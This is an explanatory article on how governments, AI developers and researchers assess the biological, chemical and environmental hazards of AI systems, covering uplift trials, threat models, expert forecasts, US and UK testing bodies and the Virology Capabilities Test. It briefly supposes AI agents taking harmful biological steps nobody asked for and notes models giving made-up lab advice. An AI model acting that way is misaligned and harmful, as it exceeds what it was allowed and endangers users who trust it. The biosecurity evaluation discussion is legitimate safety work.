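# Assessing the biological, chemical and environmental hazards of AI systems

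## What is assessed, and who does the assessing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, design proteins, and run scientific software for hours with little supervision. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and outside researchers have tried to work out whether such systems could contribute to physical harm, such as a deliberate outbreak, a poisoning, a laboratory accident or air pollution around a data centre. Their methods range from question sets that a computer can mark to trials in which beginners do laboratory work with access to a chatbot. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from older disciplines, particularly chemical safety, and people debating AI and bioweapons in public often use the terms interchangeably.

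### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, even if no one is ever exposed to it, such as a drum of chlorine in a locked store. Exposure happens when people come into contact with the hazard, for example if the drum leaks and people living downwind breathe the gas. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a severe hazard kept behind good locks can pose less risk than a moderate one in a school corridor.

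The hazard of an AI model is usually an ability, such as helping a user work out why a delicate experiment failed. Exposure depends on who can use the model, what they want, and whether they have the laboratory, materials and skill to act on what they learn. It also depends on safeguards that limit harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on users.

Many tests measure only a model's ability. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models). *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) rightly notes that the findings do not establish that a model can produce a biological weapon. Estimating risk from a score requires a threat model, which is a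 stated account of who might cause harm, what skills and resources they would have, and where AI might help them.

### Four routes to harm

Deliberate misuse, in which someone who wants to hurt people uses an AI system to get further than they otherwise would, gets most of the attention. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides this concern in two. AI may lower the barriers to entry, so that people with little training can do what once took specialists, or it may raise the ceiling of harm, so that experts can make something more harmful. A trial with novices helps assess the first risk but is close to useless for assessing the second.

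Accidents can happen without ill intent, for example if a student follows a chatbot's confident but wrong advice about a chemical reaction. The US Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and gave made-up answers, according to Axios' *DHS*, a news summary of the department's report. Such errors probably hinder would-be attackers, but they endanger honest users who trust the answers.

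The third route is an AI agent taking a harmful step that nobody asked for. An agent is a system that plans, uses software tools and carries out many steps by itself. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may run parts of biological workflows with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt. This forecast concerns systems connected to laboratories and design software, and there is less evidence for it than for misuse.

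The last things assessed are the physical effects of running AI. Data centres use electricity and water, and their generators emit pollutants. These effects are the same whether or not a model refuses dangerous questions. Hazard, exposure and risk have their original meanings here, and people can measure them with instruments.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), instead sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Accidents and errant agents would both fall largely under malfunctions, although a laboratory safety officer and an AI engineer would prevent them in quite different ways.

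Biologists distinguish between biosecurity and biosafety. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft, misuse and deliberate release of biological materials or knowledge, for example by locking freezers. Biosafety is the prevention of accidents and unintended exposure or release, for example by wearing gloves.

### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Evaluators usually measure it with a randomised trial. They give one group the model and another group ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare success rates.

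uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Suppose 5 of 50 people finish a task without the model and 10 of 50 finish it with the model. The success rate has risen by ten percentage points, which can also be reported as a doubling, and the choice of description greatly affects how large the result sounds.

In measuring uplift, choosing the comparison group is harder than doing the arithmetic. Signature Science (2026), a US consulting firm that runs uplift studies, reproduces a definition from a paper led by the research organisation RAND, in which uplift is measured "relative to a status quo". That status quo has changed since 2023, when it meant a search engine and some textbooks, because search engines have begun to return AI-written answers. Official guidance is still in draft. On 24 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened *Towards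 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US federal government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

Marginal risk is narrower. It is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the internet and models already released. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, 18% with a model anyone can download, and 20% with a new model. The new model gives ten percentage points of uplift over the internet alone, but two over what was already available when it was released. Both comparisons are valid, and a developer deciding on a release has good reason to care about the second. But a company that compares each model only with the one before could report a small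 marginal risk every time while the total risk grows over the years.

Paper tests don't measure the practical skill needed to grow and handle organisms. That skill depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to write down. To find out whether a chatbot can make up for a lack of tacit knowledge, evaluators need a wet lab, where people handle physical biological or chemical materials. They cannot give volunteers a dangerous pathogen, so they set a proxy task, which is a harmless task chosen because it requires skills similar to those of concern. How similar the skills are is a matter of judgement, and every conclusion from a proxy task depends on it.

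### Chatbots, agents and biological design models

Assessors also have to decide which kind of AI they are assessing. General-purpose models, which power chatbots and most agents, handle ordinary language and a wide range of tasks. A biological AI tool is a model for biological data or design. It may predict the effect of a genetic change or propose a new protein, and it typically needs input that only a specialist can prepare. In a 2024 notice quoted by the trade news site MeriTalk, US officials defined chemical and biological models as ones that aid the "analysis, prediction, or generation" of new sequences, structures or functions.

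The need for specialist input used to be a modest barrier to using biological tools. Agents may be lowering it, since a general-purpose agent can choose a tool, prepare the files and interpret the output for someone who could do none of these. Testing only the chatbot or only the biological design model would therefore miss what the two can do together. RAND tested seven leading agents on choosing suitable biological tools for a task, then studied how agents engaged with two such tools.

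### What each assessor can see

Developers see more than outside assessors because they can test a model before anyone else has it, test versions without the trained refusals, and see how customers use the product. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). EconoTimes counted five flagged instances between December 2025 and August 2026, and noted that Anthropic did not claim the users intended harm. An outside body could hardly have found those cases. But Anthropic, which has a product to sell, also decides what to look for and what to publish.

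Government institutes also assess models, using the access that companies agree to give them. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and says it has "priority access to top models". Its American counterpart is part of NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre contracts out some of its biology and chemistry work. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025) announced an agreement worth up to $3 million to develop benchmarks of the chemical and biological abilities and safety of leading models. The firm also offers laboratory uplift studies and red teaming, in which specialists pose as malicious users and look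 for weaknesses.

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have resources that start-ups lack. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, also has biologists, supercomputers and staff with security clearances. It has set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group to study the benefits and risks of AI tools.

Intelligence agencies can supply information about people's intentions, which tests of a model cannot. MI5, the UK's domestic security service, launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026 that draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned on 13 October that AI could change the biological weapons threat but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, EconoTimes reported. The intelligence behind his warning is not public.

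Independent evaluators mostly have the same access to models as customers. With a closed model, they normally get the public version, safeguards included, which limits the depth of their tests because they cannot easily tell whether the model lacks information or is withholding it. They can still test many models. SecureBio, a US non-profit, ran one of its tests on 52 models from ten developers, with some models dating back to 2022 (*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 2026). Developers' own reports rarely cover such a wide range. RAND evaluates general-purpose agents and design tools, and Active Site, a research group, runs laboratory trials with novices. Independent and official work also overlap to some extent. SecureBio briefed CAISI staff working on biological standards in 2025 and gave a national security briefing on what leading models can do.

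None of these bodies assesses pollution from data centres. Neither CAISI's list of duties nor the UK institute's mission statement mentions pollution. That work falls to environmental regulators and academic researchers, who have little connection to the people testing chatbots.

### From the 2023 order to the present centre

Much of the American work goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order called for an assessment of whether AI could help someone develop biological weapons, gave the national laboratories a part in evaluating leading models, and led to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. It also called for guidelines on assessing the safety of powerful general models. The institute's second draft of such guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has an appendix on chemical and biological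 misuse.

The Department of Homeland Security delivered its assessment to the White House in April 2024 and released it to the public later. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists the main proposals: standards for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from language models, a common framework for testing models before release and reporting afterward, and criteria for keeping some sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that could be used to train AI. The department also noted that the United States had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office responsible, told FedScoop that the companies all wanted to do a good job on these threats but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

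In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI to test how much ChatGPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe standard protocol in a laboratory. Earlier evaluations had found that ChatGPT-4 gave a mild uplift in information relevant to biological threats, but they used written exercises and gave the model only text. ChatGPT-4o could also take in images and speech. Los Alamos presented the new work as the first experiment of its kind, and a pilot study followed.

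On 4 October 2024, the AI Safety Institute turned to specialised models, asking the public how developers should assess and reduce the risks of chemical and biological models. Replies were due by 3 December. It asked about current and future methods, which suggests that officials did not consider any method settled. One reply was *RFI Response*, by Batalis and Venkatram (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

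In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued the institute's testing. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May the centre expanded its testing agreements with companies, and that its next director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement essential to understanding the national security implications of leading models. The Commerce Department then removed the part of its website describing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, according to Transformer's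 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Fall resigned after a few months.

By November the government had renamed the body again, as CAISSI, and the head of NIST was also its acting director. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. It also cited two former officials who said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could soften the centre's findings, while others think it might bring more prominence and money.

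The centre's formal remit has not shrunk. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks to study. The centre is also to develop methods and conduct evaluations with the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, so it still has a formal route to the national laboratories.

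### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab's stated mission is to strengthen biosecurity "by harnessing frontier AI". Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. These tasks do not include testing models for dangerous abilities. The lab may well reduce risk by making an outbreak less deadly, without assessing how hazardous a given model is.

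The headline figure of £300 million includes £100 million from the government. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, together with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. This programme already gives vetted developers and US government partners access to OpenAI's biology model, according to the company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share is not cash. The value of credits depends on the price the seller sets, and they cannot be used to pay for technicians or freezers.

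Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its biological models and expertise. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It is part of a wider initiative with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

### Why so much of the work stays unpublished

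Some of the secrecy is inherent to the subject, because a good test question about a dangerous pathogen reveals which step is hard, and a full record of what a model got right could serve as a set of instructions. Evaluators therefore publish scores but withhold the questions, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was or whether it tested the right thing.

The Homeland Security report recommended background checks or clearances for evaluators who receive training on specific threats. It also recommended that federal agencies share common guidance on what information about AI and chemical and biological weapons to classify. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations. Results that the national laboratories and intelligence agencies produce on classified systems stay on those systems, and even a list of what they have tested may be secret.

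Commercial confidentiality can also limit what testing institutes publish. Where testing depends on voluntary agreements, an institute that published results against a company's wishes might be refused access to that company's next model.

Some of the secrecy is a political choice. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber operations. The benchmarking does not cover biology, but it shows that the government is moving towards classified testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office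 of Senator Budd, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August but had not released it by 10 September.

ABC News overstated the case when it said that the American centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's news list includes assessments of two Chinese models that came out after the June order, joint work with the UK institute, and the November draft on uplift. The centre does seem to have stopped publishing assessments of American companies' models, which are the ones most people use.

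A public account of this field therefore relies on developers' own reports, non-profit benchmarks, academic trials and whatever the British institute chooses to release. This material probably over-represents question-and-answer tests, which are cheap to run and easy to summarise safely, and under-represents work with real materials or intelligence about real groups. The unpublished work could be more alarming or more reassuring, and nobody without a security clearance can tell which. An agency's silence about a model is not evidence that the model is safe. If an official gives a warning without explaining its basis, it deserves some weight but cannot settle how large the risk is.

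## Threat models and expert judgement

Before assessors write test questions or recruit volunteers, they have to decide which people they are worried about and what those people are trying to do. A chatbot that explains basic laboratory technique, for example, could help a first-year student a great deal but a professor not at all. Assessors make this decision differently, which causes much of the apparent conflict between published findings.

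### What goes into a threat model

A usable threat model describes the actor, the actor's means, and the broad stages between wanting to cause harm and causing it. These stages can be abstract, such as planning, getting materials, doing the technical work, and using the result. At each stage, the assessor asks whether this actor would get stuck today and whether an AI system would help.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a threat model in which a novice tries to plan the reconstruction of a known virus. To judge marginal risk, the developer compared Beam's help with that of Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Because the virus was known, the exercise did not test whether Beam could do original research. The developer concedes that one pathogen may not be representative of others, and says it chose the pathogen and the attacker "to provide the most convincing evidence to the broadest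 set of stakeholders". That aim is sensible for a company that has to persuade people, but it could lead to a different choice from asking which attack is most likely or which would be worst.

Some assessors define the threat and the basis for comparison in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers only scenarios in which chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons cause at least 100 casualties. It measures uplift against other public resources, such as internet search and community forums. Setting these criteria early makes it harder to change them once the results are in. But the 100-casualty minimum is also a choice, and it excludes a poisoning that harms 20 people.

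Assessors have no standard list of threats to choose from. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos, notes that the field has no agreed scheme of what the risks of AI in biology are and how they relate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes one result of this. The US National Academies found that biological design tools could not autonomously produce a pandemic-level pathogen. RAND, which looked mainly at general-purpose language models, warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. The first finding sounds reassuring and the second alarming, but both could be true because they concern different kinds of AI.

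Sceptics have complained that threat models are vague. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged policymakers to work towards more precise threat models and tests with clear controls before requiring assessments that lack rigour. Threat models have since become more precise, and at least one now includes numbers.

### Why uplift is not risk

Take an invented trial in which 5% of participants complete a task without a model and 15% complete it with one. The uplift is ten percentage points, and the success rate has tripled. Getting from there to an estimate of harm takes several more numbers:

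expected harm per year = attempts per year × P(stage 1) × P(stage 2) × … × harm if every stage succeeds

Each probability is the chance of getting through a stage for someone who has got through the stages before it.

Suppose that two people a year make a serious attempt, that the trial's task represents the first of two stages, and that 1% of those who pass the first stage also pass the second. Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. With the model, it triples from this very low base to 0.003 a year, or about one in 330 years. If this kind of attacker could never pass the second stage, or if nobody tried, the higher success rate in the first stage would make no difference. Tripling may also be an overestimate, because people who pass the first stage only with a chatbot's help are probably less capable than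 those who pass unaided, and a smaller share of them may pass the second.

A trial of one task can also understate the risk. If the model also triples the second probability, from 1% to 3%, the expected number of attacks is nine times what it was. If the better odds then lead four people a year to try instead of two, the expected number is eighteen times the original.

Righetti (2025), of the AI policy non-profit GovAI, put real estimates into a chain of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The threat model is narrow, covering only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The calculation has six inputs, which cover how many people of a given type exist, how many could do the laboratory work, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how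 many people would die.

Righetti then supposed that AI let a further 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and also helped with operational planning. The estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Both probabilities are very uncertain, with overlapping 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower estimate and 0.15% to 13% for the higher. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

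The ten added percentage points only partly explain the sevenfold increase. They raise Righetti's figure for graduates from 1% to 11%, an elevenfold rise, but Righetti also assumes that the share of capable graduates who would try doubles. This second assumption is about motive, so testing a model cannot verify it.

### Beginners, trained scientists or states

One reason to worry about beginners is that they far outnumber experts. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. If lack of skill stops most people who would like to cause mass harm, a tool that gives beginners that skill adds far more potential attackers than one that makes experts a little better. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government, but it does little to restrain someone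 who expects to die.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, gives much weight to whether AI can replace expertise. Two of the warning signs Panjabi watches for are evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that once required an expert's judgement, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work demands. There is a dispute over how much of the tacit knowledge gained through such experience a chatbot can replace, and laboratory trials have begun to test this.

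Novices are also easier to study than scientists. Researchers can recruit a hundred people with no laboratory experience, split them at random and expect two similar groups. Scientists differ far more from one another, and there are fewer of them to recruit. This probably explains some of the field's attention to novices, but it is not evidence about whether novices or scientists are more dangerous.

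Those who would start threat modelling with trained scientists cite past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior government biodefence researcher, who died before any trial. People like these already have most of what they need. If a specific gap holds them back, a model that fills it may be enough, whereas a beginner would need help with almost everything.

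They also argue that models will provide uplift to experts before novices. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they can benefit from a model that would mislead a novice. By the time a model can guide a novice through a whole process, it will have been helping experts solve individual problems for some time. A government or company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would therefore act late, perhaps by years. This matters for developers' capability thresholds, some of which refer to novices.

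The argument about timing is plausible but doesn't hold in every case. A model might be very good at explaining what every expert already knows, which would help beginners but not experts. Experts also have less room to improve at routine tasks. People with intermediate expertise may gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields.

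The table below uses Righetti's inputs for a rough comparison of the groups. Each arrow runs from the baseline to the scenario with more capable AI. The last column is the product of the other three, and leaves out the chances that the authorities stop an attacker or that the attack fizzles out.

| Group | Number of people | Share able to do the laboratory work | Attempts a year per million able people | Attempts by able people per 1,000 years |
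|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 9 → 18 |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 6 → 132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 2 → 40 |

In the baseline scenario, people with doctorates account for about half of the capable attempts. With more capable AI, they account for about a tenth, although their number of attempts doubles. So both sides could be right: experts may be the larger concern now, and people with less training the larger concern later. But the result depends heavily on the fourth column, which is a guess about rare intentions. If the two less trained groups were a tenth as inclined to try as Righetti supposes, they would together produce about 17 attempts in the second scenario, about as many as the 18 from people with doctorates.

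Righetti leaves states out because they need a different calculation. A government has laboratories, money and trained staff, so help with basic technique adds little. The concern is whether AI would let its scientists work faster or make something more harmful. It also doesn't make sense to estimate how many governments per million will try, because each attempt is a political decision. The strongest reasons to put states first are scale and persistence, since a state can sustain a programme for years and through many failures.

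There is also some evidence from how AI has been used. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote of the five cases it had disrupted that "significant dual-use research efforts are associated with state actors of concern" (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Dual-use research has both beneficial and harmful applications. Anthropic added that the cases did not show an imminent threat. The other difficulty with a state-centred model is that capable states do not need AI to build biological weapons. The Soviet Union built a huge programme without it, so it would be very hard to show what a chatbot adds to a modern one.

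### The 2026 national security survey

Assessors ask experts because many of the inputs they need cannot be measured. The most widely repeated figure in 2026 came from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Bettelheim and Owens described a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

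The original report supports a weaker claim. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked or were working for the US government. Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, which was optional and meant for people with relevant expertise. The 70% is a share of that group, or about 17 people. Of those who answered the question, 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk, 37% said it would within two to three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so.

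The smaller group is better qualified to answer, since most of its members specialise in these weapons, but with only 25 people, each answer moves the result by about four percentage points. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, and this sample was not random. IST recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say probably over-represents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also supported the survey.

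The question also did not quantify "meaningfully", and its answer options did not specify an attacker. In written comments, respondents split over whether small groups or state programmes were the main threat, so two people who both chose "already" may have had different dangers in mind. They also disagreed about whether AI's ability to design pathogens is a practical risk, and some insisted that physical production and delivery remain the real obstacles. They agreed more about whether AI favours attackers or defenders in this area, with 52% saying attackers and 12% defenders. More respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI worsening the dual-use problem in biology (64%) than in chemistry (41%).

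At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said she was surprised by how much the respondents agreed (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). She hears more disagreement from people who build biological models or have laboratory experience. (She also misread the result, giving 70% for "already" and a further 33% for later.) The contrast between professions suggests that the 70% partly reflects how security officials think about threats, and that a survey of virologists might have come out differently.

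### Forecasts with probabilities

Other surveys have asked for probabilities, which are easier to compare and, in principle, to check. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

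Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts stood by their forecasts, their estimate of the risk should have risen about fivefold.

In a later survey, conducted after August 2025 and reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median was 0.3% again. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different and the definition was slightly wider, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, people seem to find a test score more alarming when it is hypothetical than when a model has achieved it, which is a reason to be careful with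 any forecast of the form "if models can do X, the risk will be Y".

The same survey includes a forecast that can be checked against an outcome, which is rare. Parry and colleagues asked experts to predict the results of a laboratory trial by Active Site in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 12% would finish the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest out at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But only 17 virologists took part, so the gap between them and the other forecasters could be chance.

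Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, respondents put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubled their estimate. This fits the arithmetic above, since they saw novices' laboratory skill as one stage among several, and deliberate attack as only one source of outbreaks because the question also covered accidents.

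Forecasts like these are most useful for showing which assumptions change forecasters' estimates, and by how much. Williams and colleagues, for instance, found that experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The absolute numbers are less precise than they look. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first-round answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

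### Few cases, and overlapping panels

Expert estimates can be expected to vary widely because there is almost nothing to calibrate them against. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against outcomes and learn from their errors every week. But no one has ever caused a mass-casualty outbreak with an AI system's help, and even ordinary bioterrorism is so rare that experts have to reason from a handful of cases. Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same case. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, which one expert may take as proof that such attacks are difficult, while another may see the kind of group that a good chatbot might have helped.

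People who assess these hazards rely on assumptions they share with their colleagues. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, in which the biological risk specialists' estimates of the danger from engineered pathogens differed from the superforecasters' by up to a factor of 100. Specialists may know things that generalists do not, but people who think a danger is large are also more likely to make a career of studying it, and a survey cannot separate the two explanations.

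The recent surveys are not independent. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute co-wrote the IST report and both of the later forecasting studies, and helped run the survey behind Righetti's estimates. Her involvement brings consistency and skill. Williams and colleagues also drew some of their experts from AI and biosecurity workshops, where people read the same papers and hear the same arguments. Several surveys that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

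The forecasts in one older survey can now be checked against events. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published the views of 85 of the 132 experts on weapons of mass destruction whom he and his staff had picked. Their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within ten years was 20%, and the average was 32.6%, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found that, nearly two decades later, neither this nor any other attack the survey asked about had happened.

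This refutes the experts who answered 100%, but one outcome is little evidence for or against the other estimates. The median expert could still have been right, since an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Lugar had warned that the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues traced the documents that cited it up to mid-2023 and found that most left out the warning. The IST figure began to lose its qualifications within days of publication, when 25 specialists were described as "more than 100" experts.

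## Tests of what models know and can do on their own

The most direct way to find out what a model knows about biology is to give it an exam, and developers often do. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model documentation, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Exams are easy to repeat, and evaluators can give the same questions to every company's models year after year, but it is much harder to work out what a score implies about danger.

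### How SecureBio wrote its virology exam

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was one of the three benchmarks that Epoch AI found most often. SecureBio built it to measure how well a model could help a virologist troubleshoot an experiment. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and the test-taker must identify the cause or choose the next step. SecureBio wanted to test the tacit knowledge that virologists pick up from colleagues.

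SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the questions were written and selected. SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. All had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identity. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed any that they answered correctly. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

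SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining questions cover methods that scientists routinely use for legitimate research. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at troubleshooting that could help with harmful as well as useful work, not that it has given anyone dangerous information.

In the format SecureBio prefers, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

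### Why virologists score about 22%

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the methods they had named as their strengths. The virologists averaged 22.1%, which is surprisingly low for specialists in their specialty and needs explaining before anyone compares a model's score with it.

All-or-nothing marking is part of the explanation. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist's chance of getting the whole question right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. A model that judged 92% of statements correctly would score 0.92⁶, or about 61%. Real statements are not independent of one another, so these figures are not estimates of anyone's true accuracy, but they show how the marking can turn a moderate advantage into a score nearly three times as high.

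SecureBio offers another explanation. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists were worse than expected at matching that consensus. A model was trained on papers, forum posts and patents from the whole field, so SecureBio thinks its answers reflect "the wisdom of the crowd". If so, consulting a high-scoring model is more like asking a group of helpful colleagues than asking one brilliant virologist, which is still very useful to someone who has no such colleagues.

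It also means that the test partly measures agreement with the key. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. When the test-takers are better than the people who wrote the key, either side could be wrong, and even a perfect virologist would probably score somewhat below 100%.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. OpenAI's o3 later scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. This comparison is fairer than setting a model's overall score beside the virologists' 22% baseline. The model answered every question, while the virologists answered only those in their own areas, which probably gives the virologists an advantage.

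The baseline varies a little between publications, but the differences are small compared with the gap between people and current models. SecureBio's latest chart gives 21.6%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21.1% for the questions without images and lists 279 questions in all, presumably because SecureBio has revised the set.

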